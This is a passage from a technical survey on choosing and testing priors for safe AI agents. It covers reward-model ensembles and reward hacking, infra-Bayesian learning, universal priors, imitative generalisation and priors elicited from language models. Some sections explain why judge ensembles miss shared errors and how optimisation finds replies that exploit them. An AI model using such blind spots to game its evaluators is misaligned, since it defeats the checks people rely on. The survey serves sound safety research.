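The formula covers three rules of thumb that researchers already used: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The variance rule can subtract too much. At β = 0.1, it would value this reply at −0.09, lower than any of the ten models' scores. With only five reward models, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. None of these rules helps if the models' disagreement doesn't reflect their real errors.

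### When every reward model makes the same mistake

How much an ensemble helps depends on how far its members' errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure this by the number of independent judges that would be as accurate. For J judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ):

| Correlation | 5 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth |
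|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the judges overrate the winner when a system generates K replies and picks the one with the highest average score. The bound grows with the square root of log K, so going from 10 replies to 10,000 doubles it. For 100 replies and no constant bias, the bound is 3.0 standard deviations with one judge, 2.4 with five judges that have a correlation of 0.5, and still 2.2 with a hundred such judges.

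Disagreement among judges is a poor warning of shared errors. If five judges' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance among their scores averages 10% of one judge's error variance, while the error variance of their mean is 92% of one judge's. A rule that subtracts the observed variance would subtract far too little. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' own scores can't reveal a shared error. If every judge adds two points for length, their scores are the same as they would be if longer replies really were two points better.

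Developers tend to fine-tune the judges from related pretrained models on the same human comparisons, so the judges share both a prior and their data. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier experiments in which ensembles did better when their members differed before fine-tuning, though all the members still made some of the same mistakes. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds that all the members may err in the same way on replies unlike their training data, and optimisation tends to find such replies.

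Detecting an error shared by a whole ensemble requires evidence from outside it. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because its own random errors look the same as an error that all the other judges share. Two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a judge built differently, can distinguish random errors from shared ones. This works for mathematics or code, where exact checkers exist. In the teacher experiment, an ensemble of sentiment classifiers would probably have agreed, correctly, that an empty reply is neutral. The mistake was rewarding sentiment, and adding more classifiers would not have exposed it.

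## Using a set of priors instead of one

A system that rates each reply by the lowest score it gets from ten reward models is judging replies by their worst case. Decision theorists apply the same rule to priors. An agent that can't justify any single prior keeps a set of them and calculates each action's expected value under every prior in the set. It then takes the action whose lowest expected value is highest.

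### Choosing by the worst prior

Suppose an action is worth 1, or −10 if there is a hidden flaw, and asking a human is worth 0.2. If the probability of a flaw is p, acting is worth 1 − 11p on average. With a single prior of 5%, acting is worth 0.45, so the agent acts. If the agent instead considers every prior from 2% to 30%, the value of acting ranges from 0.78 down to −2.3, so the agent asks. Acting and asking are worth the same when p is about 7.3%.

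A single prior of 30% would have led to the same choice, because a flaw can only make acting worse. The rule differs from using any single prior when the worst prior for one action is the best prior for another. For example, suppose between 30% and 70% of the balls in a bag are red and the rest are black. The agent can bet on either colour, which pays 1 if that colour is drawn, or take a sure 0.4. Under any single prior, at least one of the bets is worth 0.5 or more, so a Bayesian agent bets. An agent that uses the whole set values each bet at 0.3, its worst case, and takes the 0.4. It would still bet if a coin toss picked the colour, because that bet is worth 0.5 whatever is in the bag.

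In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves as if they had a set of priors and chose the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. They called this rule maxmin expected utility. Under one of the axioms, a mix of two equally good options is never worse than either one, as with the coin toss. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for uncertainty that no single probability captures. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also plans for a worst case, but it takes its models from a single posterior.

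### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning built on this rule, in a series of forum posts that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial, such as "every other bit is a 0". This example is the set of all probability distributions that put a 0 in every other place, with no restriction on the remaining bits.

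Using a set of priors relaxes the realizability assumption, because the agent only needs a hypothesis that is correct about the part of the world it covers. Several hypotheses can then be true at once, such as "every other bit is a 0" and "every fourth bit is a 0". A world too complicated for the agent to model may still have simple regularities that the agent can learn and use.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans and cooks among people. A hypothesis can use fixed probabilities to describe fairly well the robot's own movements and the objects it handles. People are harder to predict and may react to what the robot did earlier, so the hypothesis gives only a set of probabilities for their behaviour. It remains true even if people behave differently every day or work against the robot, as long as the probabilities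 of their behaviour stay within the set.

### What the regret bounds promise

Regret is the reward an agent loses because it has to learn. Appel and Kosoy measure it against the best reward that a true hypothesis guarantees:

regret = number of rounds × best guaranteed reward per round − expected total reward

Suppose one true hypothesis implies that the robot can clean the kitchen at night with at least 70% success, whatever people do, and another implies only that it can clean in the morning with at least 50% success. An algorithm with low regret on both will eventually average about 70% success or more. If cleaning at noon would succeed 95% of the time but no hypothesis implies this, the bound still guarantees only about 70%.

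For robots that act in episodes, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound on total loss that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the bound on average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The best earlier bound grew with the number of episodes to the power 2/3. But the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. In a world with ten states and four actions, it becomes the better bound only after about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms and putting rewards on the same scale. The algorithm is also too slow to use, and nobody knows whether a fast one can achieve the same bound. Kosoy's earlier *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) treated single choices between options and also left efficient algorithms as an open problem.

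The general method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some starting wealth, and it gains wealth when the market's predictions fall outside the set that the hypothesis allows. One extra bettor gains when the market's predicted reward is too high. The market sets its odds so that total wealth never changes, and no bettor can hold more than all of it, which limits the total error. With a million hypotheses and 99% confidence, the bound on the total error is about 19, and with a billion it is about 26. The starting wealth is itself a prior, and as with ordinary Bayesian learning, the error bound grows only logarithmically as a hypothesis's starting share shrinks.

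These bounds do little to rule out irreversible harm. A hypothesis counts as true only if it holds after every possible history. So if one wrong move would reduce all later rewards to zero, no true hypothesis can guarantee a reward above zero, and an agent that makes the move on the first day has no regret. The episodic version avoids this problem by starting afresh each episode, which would be impossible after a real disaster.

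### Updating a set of priors

The obvious way to update a set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. This can make an agent abandon its own plan. Diffractor and Vanessa describe a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two reward schemes applies:

| Coin and answer | Copy | Reverse heads |
|---|---|---|
| Coin shows heads, agent says "heads" | 1 | 0 |
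| Coin shows heads, agent says "tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Coin shows tails, agent says "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin shows tails, agent says "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows. This plan is worth 0.5 under the first scheme and 0.75 under the second, so the agent is guaranteed at least 0.5 on average. Saying what the coin shows would be worth 1 under the first scheme but only 0.25 under the second.

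Now the coin shows heads. Both schemes gave this a probability of one half, so the update doesn't change the set. Either answer now has a worst-case payoff of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to say "tails". A bonus of 0.01 for saying "heads" would make it break its plan.

Infra-Bayesianism fixes this by attaching two numbers to each prior in the set. One is a weight, and the other is the reward the agent would have received if the coin had landed the other way.

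value = weight × expected reward from here + reserve

After heads, both weights are 0.5, and the reserves are 0.5 under the first scheme and 0.25 under the second. Saying "heads" is worth 1 under the first scheme and 0.25 under the second, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 under the first and 0.75 under the second. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails", as it planned.

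The repair also helps with the problem Neth raises, that an agent with a set of probabilities may turn down free information. An agent that sticks to its plans can always plan to ignore what it hears, so listening never lowers its guaranteed reward. However, the repair makes the agent's beliefs depend on its goals, because the reserve is an amount of reward. The agent also has to know what it would have done in situations that never arose.

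### A working agent and the price of caution

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The agent handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change. When they gave it a set with a single member, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

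In the main experiment, an agent chose repeatedly between two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, without being told which was which. In risky worlds, the better arm also occasionally gave −1,000. The reported losses are consistent with a 1% chance of this per pull and 100 pulls per run. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but none to whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected reward.

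| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The set of priors made a large difference when the single prior was badly wrong. But this comparison favors the set, because a single prior could have led to caution without being accurate. One arm gives a reward of 0.7 but, in risky worlds, has a 1% chance of −1,000. Its expected reward falls below the other arm's once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%, so a Bayesian agent with a 10% prior on risky worlds would also have been cautious.

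In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Avoiding the better arm kept it from finding out that the arm was harmless, as with the delivery robot that never tried the lift. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, so it doesn't meet Appel and Kosoy's bounds.

### Missing probability in universal agents

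A universal prior can be interpreted as a set of probability distributions. Some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance, so AIXI's probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than one. Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and gets no further reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose treating it as ignorance instead. The prior then represents every probability distribution that assigns each event at least as much probability as the prior does, however that distribution allocates the missing probability.

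They value a policy with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works when probabilities don't add up to one. Results from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) imply that this integral equals the lowest expected value over that set. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, so both interpretations give the same value.

Treating the end of an interaction as death or as ignorance can lead to different choices if zero isn't a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 2, but each use of the second has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. If ending means death, always taking the second action is worth 2/3 and always taking the first is worth 1. If ending means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1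 at every step. Always taking the second action is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses it despite the risk. The agent's caution therefore depends on the worst reward the designer allows for. *Golden Handcuffs* uses this dependence for safety, since its design can count missing rewards as −L.

The Choquet integral has the technical advantage that a program can approximate its value from below under fairly general conditions. Wyeth and Hutter add that viewing the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and that someone might find a principled way to distribute it. Their set also doesn't change the weights of the hypotheses, so it doesn't protect against a dogmatic prior.

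### Options a human cannot compare

A person can have more than one standard of value, just as an agent can have more than one prior. Benavoli and colleagues argued in December 2025 that an assistant has to allow for this. Suppose a shop manager judges refund policies by money and by fairness. Policy A scores 8 for money and 2 for fairness, and policy B scores 3 for money and 6 for fairness, so neither is better on both. If the assistant insists that the manager choose, she weighs the two standards against each other, and her weights vary a little from day to day.

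If the weight she puts on money averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks A about 71% of the time. An assistant that assumes a single utility function would treat the other 29% of her choices as errors. If A had been better by half a point on both standards, the average difference would have been the same, but she would have picked A every time. The apparent errors therefore come entirely from the trade-off between the standards. They still matter in the off-switch game, where apparent mistakes make a robot less willing to ask.

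The remedy is to let her answer that she can't compare the two. The assistant then learns two utility functions and prefers one option to another only if it is better on both. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she is rational in this wider sense, no alternative to asking her is better on both functions. This doesn't prove that asking is best, because when the options involve a trade-off, acting without her may be equally acceptable by this test. The designer therefore still needs a rule that makes the assistant wait. A worst-case rule would choose B, whose lowest score is 3 rather than 2, but that assumes that a point of money and a point of fairness are worth the same.

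They also disagree that the assistant itself needs a set of priors. In one demonstration, an ordinary Bayesian learner with a single prior recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices, some of which left several options unrejected. However, the learner knew in advance that there were two functions.

They propose giving shutdown orders absolute priority, so that the assistant compares options by obedience first and by the task only to break ties. A fixed bonus for obeying would instead have to outweigh everything the assistant could gain from its tasks, however many there were. They accept that absolute priority suits clear instructions better than vague ones. An absolute rule against killing, for example, would forbid driving, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident.

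### Choosing the set

The simplest objection to a set of priors is that someone has to choose it. In the hidden-flaw example, if the designer picks a range of 1% to 6% for the probability of a flaw, the agent acts, expecting a value of at least 0.34. But if the true probability is 50%, acting is worth −4.5 on average. Only the upper end of the range affected the decision, and the designer could get that wrong as easily as a single prior.

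Supporters of using a set of priors argue that people often know limits or regularities without knowing exact probabilities, and that a hypothesis about part of the world is easier to write than a complete one. This seems right for a robot arm or a bandit problem with known limits. Sceptics suspect that for an agent in the open world, even partial hypotheses would have to be impractically detailed to guarantee anything useful.

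A designer who wants to be safe can widen the set, but a wide enough set rules out all useful action. If the probability of the flaw ranges from 0 to 100%, the worst case for acting is −10 and the agent always asks. Evidence can narrow a moderately wide set enough for the agent to act. Suppose a test always passes a sound system and passes a flawed one only 10% of the time. After a pass, a range of 2% to 30% shrinks to between 0.2% and 4.1%, and the agent acts. But the range from 0 to 100% doesn't shrink at all, because a prior that is certain of a flaw remains certain. Asking is also an acceptable result as long as someone is there to answer.

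Worst-case reasoning can also let an absurd hypothesis determine the decision. Suppose the set allows up to a 1% chance that asking the question will set off a disaster worth −1,000. In the worst case, asking is now worth −9.8 and acting −2.3, so the agent acts without asking the human, even though no evidence supports the hypothesis. A designer who adds frightening possibilities to make an agent more careful could accidentally cause this.

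Infra-Bayesians answer that an agent needn't put everything into one set. It can keep many hypotheses, each of which is a set, assign them ordinary probabilities, and assume the worst only within each set. If the absurd hypothesis has a probability of one in a million, it lowers the value of asking by 0.001, and the agent goes back to asking. But these probabilities are a prior, and the guarantees depend on them. If the regret averaged over the prior is at most 1 unit, the regret under a true hypothesis with a probability of one in a million could still be as high as a million units. Appel and Kosoy's bounds avoid these probabilities by covering every hypothesis in a class equally, but then the designer has to limit the class.

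## Ways to choose and test a prior

If an agent uses a set of priors, someone still has to choose the set, just as someone has to choose AIXI's universal Turing machine. Designers can estimate a prior from data, derive it from a mathematical rule, or ask people or language models for one. They can then check how much a particular decision depends on the prior.

### Priors estimated from data

If enough people have shown what they want, a designer can use the frequency of each goal as a prior. *AssistanceZero* did this in a Minecraft assistance game, where an assistant tries to help a person build a house without seeing the plan. The goals came from an earlier project, CraftAssist, whose researchers had asked people to build any house they liked. Each goal fills at most 9 × 8 × 8 cells, and each cell holds one of ten kinds of block (counting air), so *AssistanceZero* puts the number of possible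 goals above 10⁴⁰⁰. It scaled down houses that were up to twice the size limit and set some of the houses aside for testing.

A prior that made every arrangement of blocks equally likely would be useless here because it would treat each cell as independent. An assistant that had watched someone place 500 blocks would have learned nothing about where the next one goes. In real houses, walls tend to continue and roofs tend to match on both sides, and an assistant can learn these patterns from examples.

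A neural network learned the resulting prior from training games, so nobody wrote it down as a formula. In each game, the simulator drew a house at random, and the network learned to predict the block in every cell from what had happened so far. Its predictions at the start of a game act as the prior, and its later predictions act as the posterior. The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers added a penalty for moving far from its earlier predictions. The network also gives each cell a separate probability, so it can't directly represent a belief such as "the wall is either all stone or all wood".

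The assistant also needed a likelihood, which was a model of how people build. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models. The models that assumed near-optimal building predicted real actions badly, and assistants trained with them did worst. The most useful models combined imitation of the recorded people with planning. When one of these models simulated the builder, the assistant placed about 26% of each unfamiliar house and reduced the builder's own actions from 245 to 179.

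Sixteen people then each built a house from the test set several times: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with one trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

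The study shows that an assistant can learn a useful prior over an enormous number of goals. But it did not test a wrong prior, because the researchers assigned each participant a house from the same collection as the training houses.

Any sample of users has a similar limit, because it can miss rare goals. A designer can estimate the spread of users' goals fairly well from a sample, and the robot in the off-switch game needed to match that spread. But if one user in 1,000 has a goal that makes some action disastrous, a random sample of 1,000 users misses that goal 37% of the time. The designer needs about 3,000 users to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. A prior copied from a sample that missed the goal gives it zero probability, and later data can't correct that. The designer therefore has to reserve some probability for goals that nobody in the sample had, but has no data on how much.

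### Neutral priors in statistics

Without data, a designer may want a prior that favours no possibility over another. The obvious choice is to give every possibility the same probability, but the resulting prior depends on how the designer describes the possibilities. Suppose a robot has an unknown failure rate. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the probability that the rate is below 1% is 1%. If instead every value of the rate's square root is equally likely, that probability is 10%.

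José-Miguel Bernardo introduced reference priors in 1979 to avoid this dependence. A reference prior is the one from which a given experiment, repeated many times, should teach the statistician as much as possible:

expected information = average over possible data of KL(posterior ‖ prior)

To construct a reference prior, the statistician picks the prior that maximizes the information the data are expected to add about the unknown quantity as the number of repetitions grows. In simple problems with one unknown quantity, this prior matches the one given by an older rule due to Harold Jeffreys, and it expresses the same beliefs whether the statistician works with the failure rate or its square root.

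Suppose the robot has now done its task 100 times without failing. With a uniform prior over the failure rate, it estimates the rate at 1/102, or 0.98%. With the reference prior, it estimates 0.5/101, or 0.50%. A guardrail with a limit of 0.7% would stop the robot under the uniform prior but not under the reference prior, although both priors can reasonably be called neutral.

The reference prior also depends on the experiment. If the tester had planned to continue until the first failure, instead of stopping after 100 trials, the reference prior would put more weight on low failure rates, even though the robot would be the same. An agent that chooses its own actions has no fixed experiment, so it has no clearly defined reference prior. Many reference priors also have infinite total weight. Statisticians accept this if the posterior is well behaved, but a theorem that uses "the prior probability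 of the true theory" can't be applied, because there is no such number. Because reference priors are defined only in terms of information, they may also give little weight to the outcomes that would do the most damage.

### The universal prior as a neutral choice

The universal prior covers far more hypotheses, and its supporters often call it objective. Neth's dilemma is that the prior's two standard defences conflict, because real predictors have to rule out some hypotheses.

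Suppose a monitor has recorded 1,000 harmless actions as 1,000 zeros, and a predictor gives shorter programs higher prior probability. On an ordinary machine, a program that always prints 0 is shorter than one that prints 1,000 zeros and then ones, so the prediction is another zero. If the machine had a one-symbol command for the second program, the prediction would be a one. With enough data, the ideal predictors for the two machines would agree, because each universal prior gives some probability to every hypothesis that the other does.

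Computable approximations lack this safeguard, since each gives zero probability to some computable sequence. For example, a predictor that treats each bit as a fair coin toss gives an endless run of zeros probability zero, while another predictor may give that run probability one. However long the run continues, the first gives the next zero a probability of 50% and the second gives it 100%. Any two approximations, however sophisticated, may disagree forever if they rule out different sequences, and the same data can even move their predictions further apart. Designers could accept only approximations that give zero probability to the same sequences, but this would exclude some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

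Some researchers still treat the universal prior as a "gold standard" that practical systems should approximate. Sterkenburg objects that this advice rules out no computable predictor. For any such predictor, someone could design a universal machine that runs only that predictor within the time allowed, and the predictor would then count as an approximation.

He also questions whether the preference for short programs explains why the ideal predictors succeed. The convergence proof only requires giving every hypothesis some weight, and mathematicians can define the same family of predictors without mentioning program length. He thinks this leaves only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He recommends accepting that every real learner has a bias and working out which bias suits the task. Using a speed prior requires the same kind of judgement, because someone has to choose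 the machine on which to count steps.

A natural universal machine would settle which prior to use. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example of a machine that "natural" has to exclude. An ordinary machine gives the recorded result of a million coin tosses a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Another machine can be built that prints this same string when its input is a single 0. If the input starts with a 1, the machine ignores that 1 and treats the rest as the ordinary machine would. This new machine is also universal, but it gives the string a probability above one half.

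The doctored machine can imitate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the doctored one. Müller therefore hoped to identify unnatural machines by how hard they are to imitate. The machines that came up most often in the long run of the random process described earlier would have counted as natural.

Müller showed that the process never settles by constructing an endless chain of machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches one. Some restricted collections of machines do have stable frequencies, but renaming the outputs turns any such collection into another that works equally well. Müller argues that other attempts should fail for the same reason. The mathematics doesn't determine which string stands for which object, so a designer who wants short descriptions for ordinary things has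 to supply that preference.

### Priors that people approve

In 2020, Christiano suggested taking the prior from people's judgement. Few people would endorse a neural network's implicit prior as a set of beliefs. Christiano worries that a network with a poor prior might do better by developing an internal reasoner with a better prior. Like the civilisations in his argument about the universal prior, that reasoner could have its own goals. If the outer system started with a good enough prior, the reasoner would have no advantage. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that the network's implicit prior is part of why it is hard to train systems towards goals that people can't check.

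Beth Barnes later explained the method under the name imitative generalisation. In a standard example, every husky in the training photos is standing on snow, and the system must then recognise huskies on grass. The method works as follows:

1. The system proposes a text Z of background knowledge, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf".
2. People judge how plausible Z is before they look at the data.
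3. People label a sample of training photos as if Z were true, and a network learns to imitate them.
4. The system searches for the Z with the highest score.
5. People use that Z to label a sample of the new photos, and a network trained on their answers labels the rest.

The score is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with people supplying both the prior and the likelihood:

score(Z) = log prior(Z) + sum over training photos of log P(correct label | photo, Z)

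The text "if the lower half of the picture is white, it is a husky" may fit the training photos equally well, but people find it much less plausible, so it scores lower. People, rather than the network, work out how a rule learned on snow applies to grass. The network only imitates their judgments on more photos of the same kind.

A bad text can still score higher than a sensible one if it predicts the training labels better. Suppose people consider the sensible text 1,000 times as plausible, which puts it about 10 bits ahead. If the snow rule predicts the labels better by 0.001 bits per photo, it catches up after about 10,000 photos. A longer text could describe huskies and also mention that these photographers liked snow, but the search would have to find it.

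The size of Z is a harder problem, because to compete with an ordinary network, Z has to contain everything useful that the network would have learned. Christiano once imagined texts of trillions of words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion. He later came to expect a Z about as large as the network.

He proposes letting another network store the text and produce any part of it on request. People would judge the text with help from AI, for example by listening to two systems debate it and quote short passages. Nobody has shown that this leads people to the right prior for a text they can't read. Small doubts also add up. If a text makes 1,000 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 0.004%, yet a judge who sampled a few passages would probably find nothing wrong.

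Even with a good Z, training on a sample of human answers controls only the average quality of the system's answers. One reader of Christiano's proposal imagined a system that learns from N answers and then gives 10N of its own. If each answer has a 1/(10N) chance of being catastrophic, the system has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers to the N training questions, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in the 10N answers that follow. Christiano agreed that designers would need a separate defence against such rare failures.

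### Priors elicited from language models

Fine-tuning uses a pretrained model's probabilities as an implicit prior, but researchers have also begun asking language models to state priors explicitly. Riegler and Hellton (2025) found in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* that the models could suggest the correct direction of an association, but their moderately informative priors were often too confident.

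In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models about 178 statistics. To keep the models from recalling the answers, most of the statistics were for randomly defined groups, such as the average weight of US adults with a particular combination of conditions. They found that a model's prior was about as informative as five real observations. On the health questions, the prior from OpenAI's o4-mini beat an estimate based on data from five people 74% of the time, but one based on data from 30 people only 38% of the time. It was still a useful starting point, since a posterior based on it beat one based on an uninformative prior in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the subject and the amount of data.

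Models are much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) put 400 questions to eleven models and asked for intervals that would contain the truth 95% of the time. The intervals contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy or calibration.

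Errors of this size would matter in the off-switch game. If a model's errors follow a normal distribution and its 95% intervals contain the truth 44% of the time, the true standard deviation is about 3.4 times the model's estimate. Suppose a robot relies on the model's estimate that an action is worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The robot would calculate a 0.04% chance that the action is harmful, when the true chance is about 16%.

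Hobor and colleagues largely fixed the intervals with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to calculate how much to widen the intervals for other questions. But the method assumes that new questions resemble the ones with known answers, and nobody has such answers for human goals or for disasters that have never happened.

Asking several models for a prior, or asking one model several times, adds little information. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked two models from different companies how strongly each feature of a dataset should affect a prediction, such as how floor area affects the price of a house. The errors in the models' answers had correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded questions and the two models, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one. By the formula for reward-model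 ensembles given earlier, 20 answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.05 independent ones, so a method that treats them as independent becomes overconfident.

With 20 data points, the elicited priors improved predictions on six of 18 outside problems, by up to 7.4%, and made them clearly worse on four, by up to 57%. On New York house sales from after the models' training, errors were 5.8% lower than with the best conventional method. When Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with numbers, the models mostly predicted no effect for any feature, so the useful information came from the names.

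The safest approach Zou and Liu found was to mix the elicited prior with a broad one, using the data to determine the weight of each. In 40 outside tests, the mixture was never more than 7.5% worse than the best choice available, while a rule that either used or discarded the elicited prior was up to 13.9% worse. They warn that checks against data will not catch a prior that has the same bias as the data.

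The newest models may well give better estimates than those in these studies. But none of the studies tested estimates of the probability of a rare disaster, which is what a guardrail needs most.

### Measuring how much a decision depends on the prior

When designers can't show that a prior is right, they can at least find out whether an error in it would change what the agent does. Sensitivity analysis does this by mixing the chosen prior with a small share ε of another one:

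mixed prior = (1 − ε) × chosen prior + ε × other prior

The designer recalculates the decision and reports the smallest ε that reverses it. For a choice between acting and asking, let A be the sum over all hypotheses of prior × likelihood × (value of acting − value of asking) under the chosen prior, and let B be the same sum under the other prior. If A is positive and B is negative, then

smallest share that reverses the decision = A / (A − B)

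For example, suppose an agent wants to delete some old files. Deleting them is worth 1 if nobody needs them and −100 if somebody does, and asking first is worth 0.5. The chosen prior gives a 0.1% chance that somebody needs them. Before any data arrive, the expected advantage of deleting over asking is A = 0.999 × 0.5 − 0.001 × 100.5 = 0.399, so the agent deletes the files. Under a second prior that gives a 100% chance that somebody needs them, the advantage is B = −100.5. The smallest share of the second prior that, mixed into the chosen one, would remove the agent's preference for deleting is 0.399/100.899, or 0.40%.

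The agent then scans the files for signs of recent use. Unneeded files always pass the scan, and needed ones pass 10% of the time. After a pass, A is 0.489 and B is −10.05, so the share rises to 4.6%. The table adds two other priors:

| Other prior | Before the scan | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance that somebody needs the files | 21% | no share reverses it |
| Certain that somebody needs them | 0.40% | 4.6% |
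| Certain that somebody needs them for a purpose the scan can't detect | 0.40% | 0.48% |

The most damaging alternative prior always puts all its weight on a single hypothesis, so the designer can test hypotheses one at a time. An agent could also run the test itself and ask whenever the share is below a limit, which amounts to worst-case reasoning over all priors within that distance of the chosen one.

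A small share doesn't prove that the decision is wrong. If the model included a possible loss of 100,000 to which the chosen prior gave no weight, a share of four parts in a million would reverse the decision before the scan. With no upper limit on losses, the smallest share is zero for every action. The designer therefore has to decide which disasters to include and how bad they could be.

The test also can't cover a hypothesis that nobody wrote down, because mixing only moves probability among hypotheses for which the program can calculate a likelihood and a value. A designer who never thought of a use that the scan can't detect would leave out the last row of the table. The reported share needed to reverse the decision would then be 4.6%, when 0.48% is enough.

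Carey's robot with the sign error would get the best possible result, because no prior over θ changes its choice of the risky action.

A designer can add a catch-all hypothesis for whatever the model leaves out, but has to invent its predictions and losses. In the example, suppose the catch-all predicts that the scan will pass and that deleting the files will cause a loss of 100. If the designer gives it a prior probability of 1%, the agent asks before deleting the files even after a pass. At 0.1%, the agent deletes them without asking. The scan provides no evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.
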